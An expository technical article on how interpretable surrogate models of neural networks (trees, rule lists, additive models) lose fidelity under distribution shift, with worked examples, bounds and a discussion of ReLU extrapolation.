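# How interpretable surrogate models diverge from their source networks under distribution shift

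## Surrogate models and what fidelity measures

An interpretable surrogate is a simple, human-readable model fitted to imitate a trained neural network that people cannot read directly. Researchers have built surrogates since at least the 1990s for medical risk scores, loan decisions and control policies, and more recently for language models. A surrogate often agrees closely with its network on data similar to the data used to fit it. The agreement may be much weaker on other data, and people cannot tell where by examining the surrogate alone.

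Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to classify patients as high or low risk for diabetes. Nobody can follow the network's many thousands of weights, so an analyst fits a small decision tree to its outputs. The tree and the network give the same label to 95% of the patients not used to fit the tree. A doctor at a second hospital, which is considering the network, reads the tree to work out how the network would classify her own patients. But the 95% was measured on the first hospital's patients. Whether the tree matches the network as often on hers depends on how the two groups differ and how the network responds to those differences.

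Her use of the tree is ordinary. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, cite the move from one hospital to another as a reason to want readable explanations, because many of the faults people hope to find in a model matter only once the data change.

### The source network and its surrogates

The source network, f, is the trained network, and the surrogate, g, is the readable model fitted to it. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, distinguish global interpretability, where a reader can follow a model's whole logic, from local interpretability, where a reader can follow only the reasons for one decision. The doctor needs a global surrogate because she wants to reason about patients the analyst never saw. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate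 Rule Sets* (2022) lists linear models, decision trees, decision rules and additive models as the usual choices.

A decision tree is a branching series of tests on single features (is the patient over 50?). A reader follows a path from the top to a leaf, which gives the label, and each path is an if-then rule. A rule set states such rules directly. In an ordered list, the first rule that applies decides the case, so the sixth rule matters only when the first five don't apply, and some readers get this wrong. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) tested 46 graduate students on surrogates of a diabetes-risk model, which was a random forest (a large collection of trees) rather than a neural network. When asked which lines of the rule list applied to a group of patients, 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% on the matching question about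 the tree.

A linear model has one weight per feature, and one reads the sign and size of each weight. An additive model replaces the weights with curves:

$$g(x) = h_0 + h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + \dots + h_p(x_p)$$

The height of a feature's curve at a patient's value is the amount that feature adds to the score. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) fitted such curves to neural networks. They noted that when a network combines two features in a way that no sum can express, the single-feature curves absorb the best additive approximation to the interaction, and the surrogate omits the rest. The best approximation depends on which values tend to occur together in the data, so the curves partly reflect the population they were fitted on.

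A replacement model keeps part of the source network but only approximates the whole. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds one by replacing each of the network's MLP layers (the blocks that process each input position separately) with a transcoder, a sparse module that is easier to read. Researchers interpret the resulting model by tracing which learned features are active on an input and how they affect one another.

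### Fidelity belongs to a distribution

Fidelity is how closely g matches f on a stated distribution of inputs. Computing it takes a loss ℓ, which scores the mismatch on a single input, and a distribution over which to average. Lakkaraju and colleagues describe the fitting of a surrogate as a search through some readable family for the g that minimises

$$L_P(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\ell(g(x), f(x))\big]$$

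The fitting distribution P is the distribution of inputs used to fit the surrogate. If ℓ is 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match, L_P is the rate of disagreement, and fidelity is 1 − L_P. A shifted distribution Q is any other distribution on which the surrogate is used or tested. The fidelity gap is the drop in fidelity from P to Q, which equals L_Q − L_P. A tree that matches its network on 95% of patients at one hospital and 80% at another has a fidelity gap of 15 percentage points.

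Fidelity is defined with respect to the distribution P, so a fidelity figure reported without its distribution is incomplete. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by describing fidelity as faithfulness on a "use set U".

Fidelity can vary widely with the input distribution P, even when neither model changes. Lakkaraju and colleagues give an example with two features, in which the source model outputs 1 whenever x₂ is at least zero and the surrogate outputs 1 whenever x₁ is at least zero. If the two features always take the same value, fidelity is perfect, although the surrogate relies on the wrong feature. To extend their example, let x₁ and x₂ follow a joint normal distribution with means of zero and correlation ρ. The two models then agree on a share of inputs equal to 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. This share is about 95.5% when ρ = 0.99, 67% when ρ = 0.5, and 50%, the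 same as chance, when the features are independent.

The example also distinguishes two meanings of fidelity. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) contrasts external fidelity, the match between two models' predictions, with internal fidelity, the match between how the models reach them. High external fidelity does not guarantee high internal fidelity, but this difference does not affect the score while the features move together.

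Fidelity scores also depend on the choice of loss, and conventions vary. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) counts matching labels for classifiers, so higher scores are better. *ExplainReduce* (2025) reports the average loss as fidelity, so lower scores are better. Counting matching labels can make a poor surrogate look good when one label dominates. If the invented hospital's network marks 5% of patients as high-risk, a "tree" with a single leaf labeled "low risk" would match it on 95% of patients and explain nothing. Bastani and colleagues, working with data in which only 11.8% of patients had diabetes, scored fidelity with F₁, which drops when a surrogate misses the less common label or assigns it wrongly.

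The fidelity of a replacement model depends heavily on how it is run and on which text. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a version built for one prompt can exactly reproduce the original's activations on that prompt if it uses the original's attention patterns and adds a correction for the error at each layer. Without those aids, a full replacement's top prediction matches the original's on only about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large collection of text.

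### Fidelity and accuracy

Accuracy is how closely a model matches the true answers, which for the hospital means who actually has diabetes. Craven and Shavlik's early paper, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, reported both fidelity and accuracy for Trepan, an algorithm that grows a decision tree from a network's answers. On a heart-disease dataset of 303 patients, Trepan's trees agreed with their networks on 94.1% of test cases and were correct on 81.8%, against 84.5% for the networks. Fidelity could not have been estimated closely from the two accuracies alone, because models with error rates of 15.5% and 18.2% could disagree on anywhere from 2.7% to 33.7% of cases, depending on how much their errors overlap.

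*RECAST* (2026) points out that fidelity counts agreement with the source model's mistakes as well as its successes, so fidelity and accuracy need not rise and fall together. Eshbaugh (2025) gives examples where they diverge in *Faithful to What?*. He fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict a number, and scored both fidelity and accuracy with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that does no better than always guessing the average. His results and those for Trepan together cover all four combinations of high or low fidelity with high or low accuracy.

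| | Surrogate near the network's accuracy | Surrogate well below the network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher fidelity** | Heart disease, Craven and Shavlik: fidelity 94.1%, accuracy 81.8% (network 84.5%) | Insurance costs, Eshbaugh: fidelity 0.92, accuracy 0.67 (network 0.87) |
| **Lower fidelity** | DNA promoters, Craven and Shavlik: fidelity 85.7%, accuracy 87.6% (network 90.6%) | Synthetic wave, Eshbaugh: fidelity −0.01, accuracy about −0.01 (network 0.98) |

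The promoter trees, which classify stretches of DNA, were right more often than they agreed with their networks. There are only two labels, so whenever a tree and its network disagree, exactly one of them is right. The published figures imply that this was the tree on about 5.7% of test cases and the network on about 8.7%. The 5.7% is a gain for someone who wants to classify DNA, but it is error for someone who wants to know what the network does. The insurance result runs the opposite way. A linear model trained directly on the true costs reached 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the faithful surrogate. Eshbaugh reports no spread over repeated runs for that dataset, so the direction of the result deserves more weight than its size.

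### Four ways in which inputs can change

The formula for fidelity does not include the true answers, so as long as neither model is refitted, only a change in the inputs can create a fidelity gap. If diabetes became more common among patients with the same records, the accuracy of both models would change but fidelity would not.

With real data, researchers have to test whether the inputs have changed or their relation to the labels has. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a study of explanations in fraud detection, trained a classifier to tell training-period records from later ones, then gave it the fraud labels as an extra feature. The labels should have helped if the relation between features and fraud had changed. They made no detectable difference, so the study treats what happened to its explanations as the effect of a change in inputs, or covariate shift.

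Different kinds of covariate shift put a surrogate at risk in different ways. The mildest kind changes only how common familiar cases are. Suppose the invented tree agrees with the network on 99% of patients under 80 and 60% of patients 80 or older. At the first hospital, where one patient in ten is in the older group, overall fidelity is 95%. At a second hospital, where four in ten are, it is 83%. The analyst could have predicted that figure from the first hospital's records and the second hospital's age profile.

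Correlations between features can change even when each feature's own distribution stays the same. If nearly all the older patients at the first hospital take a certain drug, a tree may test for the drug where the network uses age, and the two will give different predictions at a hospital that prescribes the drug to young patients. Lakkaraju and colleagues studied this kind of change by generating synthetic data and altering only the correlations. They tested changes in the features' means and variances separately. Their real datasets, which include health records from two Californian counties, combine these kinds of change.

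A held-out test set may contain too few examples from a rare region to measure fidelity there reliably. Bastani and colleagues compared two healthcare providers and found that 1% of patients at one had a diagnosis of impaired fasting glucose, against 10% at the other. The diagnosis never appeared in the explanations fitted for the provider with the 1% rate. They trained a separate forest for each provider, so the comparison documents the change in patients and does not measure a fidelity gap. Among 1,000 held-out patients, a 1% group contains ten. Even if a surrogate matches its network on all ten, the true rate of disagreement in that group could be as high as 26%, since at that rate the surrogate would still match on all ten about one time in twenty. That much disagreement would barely change the overall fidelity score, because the group makes up only 1% of the patients.

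The last possibility is an input outside the support of P, which is the set of inputs to which P gives some probability. Prediction there is extrapolation, and a larger held-out sample from P doesn't help because it contains no such inputs. Eshbaugh tested this kind of extrapolation on Californian housing data, fitting on the middle 80% of the income range and testing on the top and bottom tenths. An input can also fall outside the support when each of its values is familiar but the combination is new. In the two-feature example with identical features, P covers only the line x₁ = x₂, so making the features independent puts practically every input off that line. If the features had a correlation of 0.99 under P, the same inputs would be rare but still inside the support. The boundaries between these situations are therefore not sharp, and data from a real second hospital will probably include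 all of them at once.

### Labels are cheap and inputs are many

Measuring a diabetes model's accuracy at a new hospital requires finding out which patients there have diabetes, which can take years. Checking whether the surrogate tree is faithful there requires only running the network on the patients' records and comparing its predictions with the tree's. Craven and Shavlik used this advantage in 1994 in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, and Trepan treats the network as an oracle that can label any input, including inputs the algorithm makes up. Bastani and colleagues likewise need only the ability to run the model on inputs they choose. Unlike accuracy under ordinary distribution shift, fidelity can therefore be measured without true labels, as long as someone can run the source network.

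The remaining choice is which inputs to use. This is simple if records from the second hospital are available. *ShapShift* (2026), for example, grows its surrogate tree on inputs from both P and Q, with the network's predictions as labels. Often, though, nobody has those records yet, and Lakkaraju and colleagues observe that people frequently do not know in advance which shifts will matter. They add that the standard remedies for covariate shift do not fit this setting, because they require data from the shifted distribution or a model that one can inspect or retrain.

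An analyst also cannot query the network on every possible input. The diabetes data of Bastani and colleagues have 384 features, and even if each were binary, there would be more than 10¹¹⁵ possible combinations. Almost all of them will never occur in a real patient. A small tree has few branches, and using them to match the network on such combinations leaves fewer for matching it on real patients.

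## Why agreement on one distribution does not settle agreement on another

In the two-feature example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, the network tests whether x₂ ≥ 0 and the surrogate tests whether x₁ ≥ 0. The models always agree when the features are identical, as in the original data. They agree 50% of the time when the features are independent and symmetric about zero, because the signs match half the time. If x₁ were always the negative of x₂, the models would almost never agree. The analyst could not have predicted which of these results to expect by testing the models on the original data.

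Two problems can cause a drop like this. The fitting data may not contain enough information to identify the right surrogate, or the surrogate's family may be too simple to contain one. The distinction matters because fixing one problem can make the other worse.

### Missing information

The rule "x₁ ≥ 0" is one of many surrogates with a perfect score on the original data, where x₁ = x₂. Any rule of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ 0 with w₁ + w₂ > 0 gives the network's labels on that data. The table lists four of these rules and their fidelity when the features are instead independent standard normal variables. That fidelity is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the rule's weights and the network's.

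| Surrogate rule | Fidelity when x₁ = x₂ | Fidelity when x₁ and x₂ are independent |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ ≥ 0 | 100% | 100% |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | 100% | 75% |
| x₁ ≥ 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ 0 | 100% | 31% |

A linear rule that agrees perfectly with the network under P may agree with it on as little as just over 25% of inputs under Q. A nonlinear rule's agreement can fall to zero, since the rule may match the network on the line x₁ = x₂ and contradict it everywhere else.

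The fitting algorithm has to return one of these rules, but they all have the same fidelity under P, so the choice may depend on the order of the columns or a random seed. Preferring simple rules doesn't settle it, because "x₁ ≥ 0" is exactly as simple as "x₂ ≥ 0". A larger sample from P doesn't help either, since every new point lies on the same line. A single input off the line, x₁ = 2, x₂ = −1, is enough to eliminate all three of the wrong rules in the table, because they output 1 there and the network outputs 0.

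*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), had already described this problem for models trained on true labels. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data. Models that differ only in their random seed then score alike on held-out data but differ on specially designed tests. They found such differences in systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. They separate underspecification from structural failures, where the wrong behaviour improves predictions on the training data. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped to predict cancer in that data, so any well-trained model would have used it.

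Research on accuracy has found that a source network is only one of the many predictors its training could have returned, which also makes the surrogate problem harder. Suppose two networks give identical labels throughout the original distribution P but different labels on 20% of the shifted distribution Q. Any surrogate has the same fidelity to both networks under P. Wherever the networks differ on Q, the surrogate must disagree with at least one of them, so it must disagree with one of the two on at least 10% of Q. An analyst who has only the labels on P cannot tell which network produced them.

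### Limited capacity

A surrogate can also fail on new inputs when the fitting data leave nothing ambiguous. Take a network that computes f(x) = x² exactly, and fit a straight line to it by least squares, with x uniform on [0, 1]. The slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, x^2)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} = \frac{1/4 - (1/2)(1/3)}{1/12} = 1$$

Suppose a network computes f(x) = x², and a linear surrogate is fitted to it by least squares on inputs drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. The fitted line is g(x) = x − 1/6. It explains 94% of the variance in the network's output and is never off by more than 1/6 on [0, 1]. At x = 3, however, the line gives 2.83 and the network gives 9.

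No other line fits better on [0, 1], and more data from that range would produce the same line, but fitting on a different range produces a different one.

| Fitting range | Best line | R² on that range | Line's value at x = 3 (network: 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | x − 1/6 | 0.94 | 2.83 |
| [0, 3] | 3x − 3/2 | 0.94 | 7.5 |
| [2, 3] | 5x − 37/6 | 0.997 | 8.83 |
| [−1, 1] | 1/3 | 0 | 0.33 |

Someone who reads the slope as the effect of x on the network would conclude that the effect is 1, 3, 5 or 0, depending on where the data lay. The first two lines even have the same R². A very high R² may only mean that the range was narrow. On [0.9, 1.1], a line fitted to x² reaches 0.999, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough interval.

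Statisticians have worked this out in general for linear regression. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, treat the coefficients as describing the best linear approximation under a given input distribution, and show that they change with that distribution when the true relation is curved. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) states that the slopes depend on the input distribution if and only if the response is nonlinear. According to *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018), the effect is larger with several features than with one. Buja and colleagues add that even when the labels contain no noise, slopes fitted to randomly sampled inputs vary from sample to sample, because each sample covers a slightly different part of the curve. This matters for surrogates because their training labels usually contain no noise.

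Refitting the surrogate several times gives a rough indication of whether the problem is missing information or limited capacity. If the refitted versions match the network equally well under P but disagree with each other on new inputs, information is missing. If they agree with each other but not with the network, limited capacity is the likelier cause. This test isn't conclusive, because an algorithm that always breaks ties by taking the first column will return the same wrong rule every time, even when the problem is missing information.

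A richer family of surrogates reduces the error due to limited capacity, but it can leave more undetermined outside the fitting range. Suppose the surrogate may follow any curve on [0, 1] and any other curve outside it. It can then match x² perfectly on [0, 1] and take any value at x = 3. *Engression* (2023), a study of extrapolation in regression, similarly concludes that whether methods that fit only the average output extrapolate correctly beyond the range of the training data depends entirely on the family of functions. Trees, additive models and networks each extrapolate differently.

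### Bounds when familiar inputs change in frequency

Some guarantees are possible if Q changes only how common familiar inputs are. Write p and q for the densities of P and Q. Disagreement under Q is then disagreement under P with each input reweighted by q(x)/p(x), so

$$L_Q(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell\big(g(x), f(x)\big)\right] \le \left(\max_x \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right) L_P(g)$$

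If a surrogate disagrees with its network on 2% of inputs under P, and no input becomes more than ten times as common under Q, the two disagree on at most 20% of inputs under Q. They reach 20% only if every disagreement falls on inputs that become exactly ten times as common. In the invented hospital example, patients aged 80 or older make up one in ten patients at the first hospital and four in ten at the second, so no kind of patient becomes more than four times as common. The surrogate and network disagree on about 5% of patients at the first hospital, so they can disagree on at most about 20% at the second, where they actually disagree on 17%.

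The bound loosens quickly as features multiply. Suppose a patient record has 20 independent yes/no features, and each goes from 50% "yes" to 60%. Few people would call that a large shift. But a record with 20 yeses becomes 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times as common, so the bound on a 2% disagreement rises to 77%. Fewer than one record in a million has 20 yeses, and the bound allows for the possibility that all the disagreements are on records like it. Using the average of the squared ratio avoids this:

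$$L_Q(g) \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right)^2\right] L_P(g)}$$

This holds when the loss counts mismatched labels, and it gives 21% for the same 20 features.

Neither formula helps when the ratio grows too fast. In the two-feature example with a correlation of 0.99, P has positive density everywhere in the plane, but if the features become independent, the ratio grows without limit as x₁ and x₂ move apart. When Q includes inputs outside the support of P, the ratio is infinite there, and a surrogate with perfect fidelity under P can have zero fidelity on those inputs.

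### Bounds from the models' own disagreements

Density ratios count every difference between P and Q, including differences that no model under consideration would respond to. If the second hospital numbers its patients differently, the two sets of records don't overlap at all, but a surrogate and network that both ignore the number are unaffected. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use a measure that leaves such differences out. Take a class H of classifiers. For each pair in H, find the set of inputs on which the two disagree, and compute how much the probability of that set changes between P and Q. Twice the largest change over all pairs is the HΔH-divergence, d. It follows directly that if the surrogate and the network both belong to H,

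$$|L_Q(g) - L_P(g)| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(P, Q)$$

For the two-feature example, let H contain just "x₁ ≥ 0" and "x₂ ≥ 0". They disagree with probability 0 under P and 1/2 under the independent version, so the bound on the change is 50 percentage points, which equals the actual change.

A class that contains a deep network is usually so rich that some pair in it will disagree almost nowhere under P and almost everywhere under Q. The bound is then close to 100% and says nothing useful. The main theorem of Ben-David and colleagues offers a way to keep H small. They wrote it for classifiers and true labels, but the network's outputs can take the place of the labels, and H can be the family of readable surrogates:

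$$L_Q(g) \le L_P(g) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(P, Q) + \lambda$$

Here λ is the lowest sum of disagreement with the network under P and under Q that any single surrogate in H can achieve. The two added terms correspond roughly to the two problems above. The divergence limits how much surrogates that agree closely under P can disagree under Q, and λ is large when no surrogate in H can match the network on both distributions.

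An analyst can estimate the divergence from unlabelled records from both distributions, provided H has a finite VC dimension (the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way). However, the published allowance for sampling error is very wide. For linear classifiers on nine features, which have a VC dimension of 10, it adds about 57 percentage points at 95% confidence with 10,000 records from each hospital. Reducing it to 5 points would take around two million records from each. Worst-case allowances like this are usually pessimistic. There is also often a simpler option. An analyst who can still run the network on 1,000 records from the second hospital can measure fidelity there to within about three points.

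The bound is therefore most useful when someone has the new records and the surrogate but can no longer run the network, perhaps because its owner has withdrawn it. It also helps an analyst who wants a guarantee for a whole family of surrogates before choosing one. But λ remains unknown without the network's outputs on Q, and finding the worst pair in H is generally intractable. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, report that earlier bounds on the error of deep networks were vacuous in practice. Their method keeps one model fixed and trains a second, the critic, to agree with it under P and disagree with it under Q. The resulting bounds were valid and informative across a wide range of benchmarks.

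For surrogates, the fixed model would be g, and the critic would stand in for the missing network. The critic's result bounds the fidelity gap only if the real network disagrees with the surrogate no more than the critic does. That result also depends on how well the search for a critic works. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the losses used in earlier searches can miss the largest disagreement even when the optimiser works well. The "surrogates" in its title are loss functions. The paper's own loss found a larger disagreement in almost 80% of the settings tested. A search that finds little disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the largest disagreement is small.

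All of this applies to surrogates that predict labels. For surrogates that predict a number, *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a related measure, the discrepancy distance, which works with other losses and is just as hard to compute.

### Rare regions in a held-out test

The bounds treat L_P as known, but in practice an analyst estimates it from a held-out test set, and a set of ordinary size can miss a rare region entirely. If a region has probability 0.001 under P, the chance that 1,000 test points include none from it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the surrogate was also fitted on 1,000 points, the chance that both samples miss the region is about 0.14. In that case, no data from the region guided the fit, and the test can't detect any disagreement with the source network there.

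If a region of inputs contains 0.1% of patients under P and 30% of patients at a second hospital, a surrogate that disagrees with the source network throughout the region loses only 0.1 percentage points of fidelity under P but 30 points at the second hospital. An analyst sampling from P would need about 3,000 test points for a 95% chance of including at least one from the region, and about 15,700 for a 95% chance of including at least ten. Someone who already suspects the region can collect or construct inputs from it directly, which takes far fewer test points, but usually nobody knows where to look. With 20 separate regions that each contain 0.1% of patients under P, a random test of 1,000 points will miss about seven regions on average, and a surrogate that is wrong in all 20 can still have 98% fidelity under P.

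Even if the two models agree on all 1,000 test points, the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence only that they disagree on at most 0.3% of P. The largest density ratio in this example is at least 0.3/0.001 = 300, so the upper bound on disagreement under Q is at least 300 × 0.3% = 90%.

### When a close fit carries over

The fidelity gap between two distributions can still be small. A surrogate with 99% fidelity keeps at least 97% fidelity under any shift that at most triples the frequency of any input. Many shifts between similar populations may stay within that limit, at least in the features the two models use.

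Fidelity can also survive much larger shifts if the surrogate's model family contains the source network. A linear function of ten features has eleven unknown numbers, so eleven noise-free queries that don't all lie in one hyperplane of the feature space determine it everywhere, including far outside the fitting data. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a general version for noisy outputs. If the model family contains the truth, ordinary maximum likelihood (choosing the parameters that make the observed outputs most probable) is the best possible method up to a constant factor, even though it uses no data from Q. The result doesn't require a limit on the density ratio. In their linear regression example, the inputs have mean zero and unit variance under P, and Q shifts only the mean, by a distance a.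 With d features and n examples, the extra error under Q grows in proportion to (a² + d)/n once n is large enough. For ten features and a shift of ten standard deviations, the extra error is eleven times what it would be without a shift, and eleven times as much data would make up for it.

Ge and colleagues argue that their assumption suits modern practice because large models are flexible enough to contain the truth, or nearly so. But analysts choose surrogates because they are small, so the assumption will usually fail for surrogates. Ge and colleagues show that when the family doesn't contain the truth, plain maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer for Q, however much data it has. Weighting the examples by q/p can correct this, but their guarantee requires the ratio to be bounded. For example, an analyst could reweight data from [0, 3] to obtain the best line for [2, 3], but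 could not do so with data from [0, 1].

The mismatch between a surrogate and its network can also grow when a shift changes how features are correlated. Suppose both models are linear in two features that have mean zero, unit variance and correlation ρ in the fitting data. If the features become independent, the average squared mismatch can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ). That factor is 2 when ρ = 0.5 and 100 when ρ = 0.99, and it has no limit when the features are identical. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, prove a comparable result for additive models under shifts that change how features combine but leave each feature's own distribution about the same. The result requires a well-conditioned covariance, which rules out features that nearly duplicate each other. It would apply to fidelity only if the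 source network were also additive, and most networks are not. Dong and Ma call their assumptions stylised, and they note that without some restriction on the shift, even two-layer networks have no guarantee outside the training support.

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) prove perhaps the most encouraging theoretical result for surrogates in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*. They study how deep a decision tree must be to approximate a fixed classifier when the tree's splits come from a simple class, meaning one with finite VC dimension. Only three cases are possible. In the first, no tree can approximate the classifier to arbitrary accuracy under every distribution. In the second, trees can, but their depth has no general limit. In the third, a single depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

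Bressan and colleagues use a running example of a classifier that labels whether points lie inside a ball. A decision tree can approximate it by splitting along arbitrary flat cuts, but not by splitting along one dimension at a time. They expect the tree to grow as the data concentrate near the ball's surface, where small errors in its shape matter most. If every distribution leaves some fixed margin outside the surface empty, a single tree of fixed depth makes no errors on any of them.

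So for some networks, limited capacity stops being a problem at a certain tree depth, whatever the shift. The theorem fixes the depth but allows the tree to differ between distributions, and Bressan and colleagues leave open how much data it takes to find a good one. In the two-feature example, a tree with the single split x₂ ≥ 0 matches the network exactly on every distribution, but an analyst whose data all lie on the line x₁ = x₂ may still end up with a split on x₁.

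## How trees, rules, additive models and ReLU networks extrapolate

Outside its fitting data, a surrogate extrapolates according to the model family the analyst chose. A decision tree repeats a constant, a straight line keeps its slope, and a polynomial keeps curving. Many source networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. The output of such a network becomes a straight line along any direction once the input is far enough out. A surrogate keeps matching its network there only if it happens to extrapolate the same way.

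### An eight-leaf tree outside its range

Take a network with one input and two ReLU units:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2)$$

Suppose a ReLU network with one input, x, outputs zero for negative x, rises with slope 1 from 0 to 2, and rises with slope 0.5 after that. An analyst fits a regression tree (a tree that predicts a number) to the network on inputs spread evenly over [0, 4], using eight leaves of equal width. Each leaf predicts the network's average output over its half-unit interval, so the predictions from left to right are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2.125, 2.375, 2.625 and 2.875.

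Where the network has slope s, the mean squared error in a leaf of width w is s²w²/12. This is 0.0208 in each of the four leaves on the left and 0.0052 in each of the four on the right. The average is 0.0130, so the root-mean-square error is about 0.11. The network's output has a variance of 0.771 on [0, 4], which makes R² about 0.98. No prediction in the range is off by more than 0.25.

The tree's last split is at x = 3.5, so it predicts 2.875 at x = 10, just as it does at x = 3.9. The network gives 6 at x = 10, and the gap of 3.125 grows by 0.5 for each further unit, reaching 8.125 at x = 20. For all negative inputs, the network gives 0 and the tree predicts 0.25, so the gap stays at 0.25 however far out the input lies. An analyst who had only the R² could not tell on which side the gap grows.

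Other surrogates fitted to the same network on the same range give quite different answers at x = 10.

| Surrogate fitted on [0, 4] | R² on [0, 4] | Prediction at x = 10 (network: 6) |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 0.973 | 7.75 |
| Tree with eight flat leaves | 0.983 | 2.875 |
| Eight rules with closed ranges, default 1.75 | 0.983 | 1.75 |
| Quadratic curve | 0.998 | 0.41 |
| Tree with two linear leaves, split at x = 2 | 1 | 6 |

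The quadratic fits better on [0, 4] than the line or the flat-leaf tree, but it has the largest error at x = 10. It peaks at x = 5.2 and then decreases without limit.

### Trees, rules and additive curves

Each leaf of a tree covers a box in the input space, and the outermost boxes extend indefinitely. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, write a tree's prediction as the average of the training outputs that share a leaf with the input. A tree surrogate, or an average of many, therefore can't predict a value outside the range of the network's outputs on the fitting data.

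Rules with open-ended conditions extrapolate like a tree's leaves, but many rules have limits on both sides. Suppose the highest glucose reading in the invented hospital's fitting data is 200. One rule list labels patients with readings from 126 to 200 as high-risk and everyone else, by default, as low-risk. A tree labels patients as high-risk if their reading is at least 126. The two surrogates agree on every patient in the fitting data, but the rule list labels a new patient with a reading of 300 as low-risk and the tree labels her as high-risk. The default is often the most common label among the cases that no rule covers, which makes it a poor guess for patients with extreme readings.

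Some trees have a small linear model in each leaf instead of a constant, and these extrapolate by continuing the slope of the outermost leaf. This worked perfectly in the table because the analyst split at exactly x = 2, where the network's slope changes. With the split at x = 1, R² on [0, 4] is still 0.992, but the right-hand leaf fits a single line across two slopes and predicts 6.89 at x = 10. The drawback of linear leaves is that the reader has to interpret a formula at the end of every path.

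An additive model extrapolates each feature's curve separately, and the result depends on how the analyst represented the curve. A curve made of bins or small trees is flat beyond its last cut. A natural cubic spline, which consists of cubic pieces joined smoothly, continues as a straight line. A cubic spline without that constraint continues its last cubic piece, which can turn sharply. If several features leave their training ranges at once, their errors add together and may cancel or accumulate.

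Held-out fidelity may not distinguish these options well. Tan and colleagues fitted two additive surrogates to the same ReLU networks, one using boosted trees and the other using splines. The typical mismatch with the network was 0.92 for both on bicycle-rental data, 0.35 for both on pneumonia data, and 1.74 versus 1.71 on loan scores. But if a spline is still sloping at the edge of the data, the two surrogates move steadily apart beyond it, and at most one can stay close to the network.

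### Why a ReLU network ends in a straight line

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. For a given input, each unit is either on, passing its sum along, or off. As long as no unit switches, every layer only multiplies and adds, so the whole network computes one affine function (a linear function plus a constant), f(x) = Vx + a. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) derives V and a from the weights and shows that the inputs sharing one on/off pattern form a convex region with flat sides. The same holds for networks with convolutional layers, skip connections or max pooling.

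The inputs tv, where v is a fixed direction and t grows from zero, form a ray. The ray cannot return to a region it has left, because each region is convex and so contains the whole segment between any two of its points. A finite network has finitely many regions, so the ray crosses finitely many boundaries and then stays in one region. From there on, the output is t(Vv) + a, a straight line in t. In the two-unit example, this final region begins at x = 2.

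The argument does not show how far out the last boundary lies, and a large network may have very many regions. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove a convergence rate for a two-layer ReLU network that is infinitely wide and trained with infinitesimal steps. Training this idealised network is equivalent to kernel regression. Along any direction v, the slope of its output approaches a constant β_v, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance along v.

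Experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks become nearly linear even sooner. They trained networks with two or four layers on quadratic, cosine, square-root and absolute-value functions, using over 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings. For each trained network, they picked 5,000 random directions and fitted a straight line to about 100 predictions along each one, from the edge of the training data out to roughly ten times its radius. More than 96% of these lines had an R² above 0.99. A straight line fitted to a true quadratic over the same range would have an R² of only about 0.96.

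Xu and colleagues compared networks with the true functions, and most of the networks extrapolated poorly. Those trained on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions matched the true function within the training range but became linear outside it. A surrogate that recovered the true quadratic would therefore be accurate everywhere but unfaithful to the network outside that range. A tree with linear leaves is more likely to match the network there, provided that the network's slope inside the last leaf continues beyond the range.

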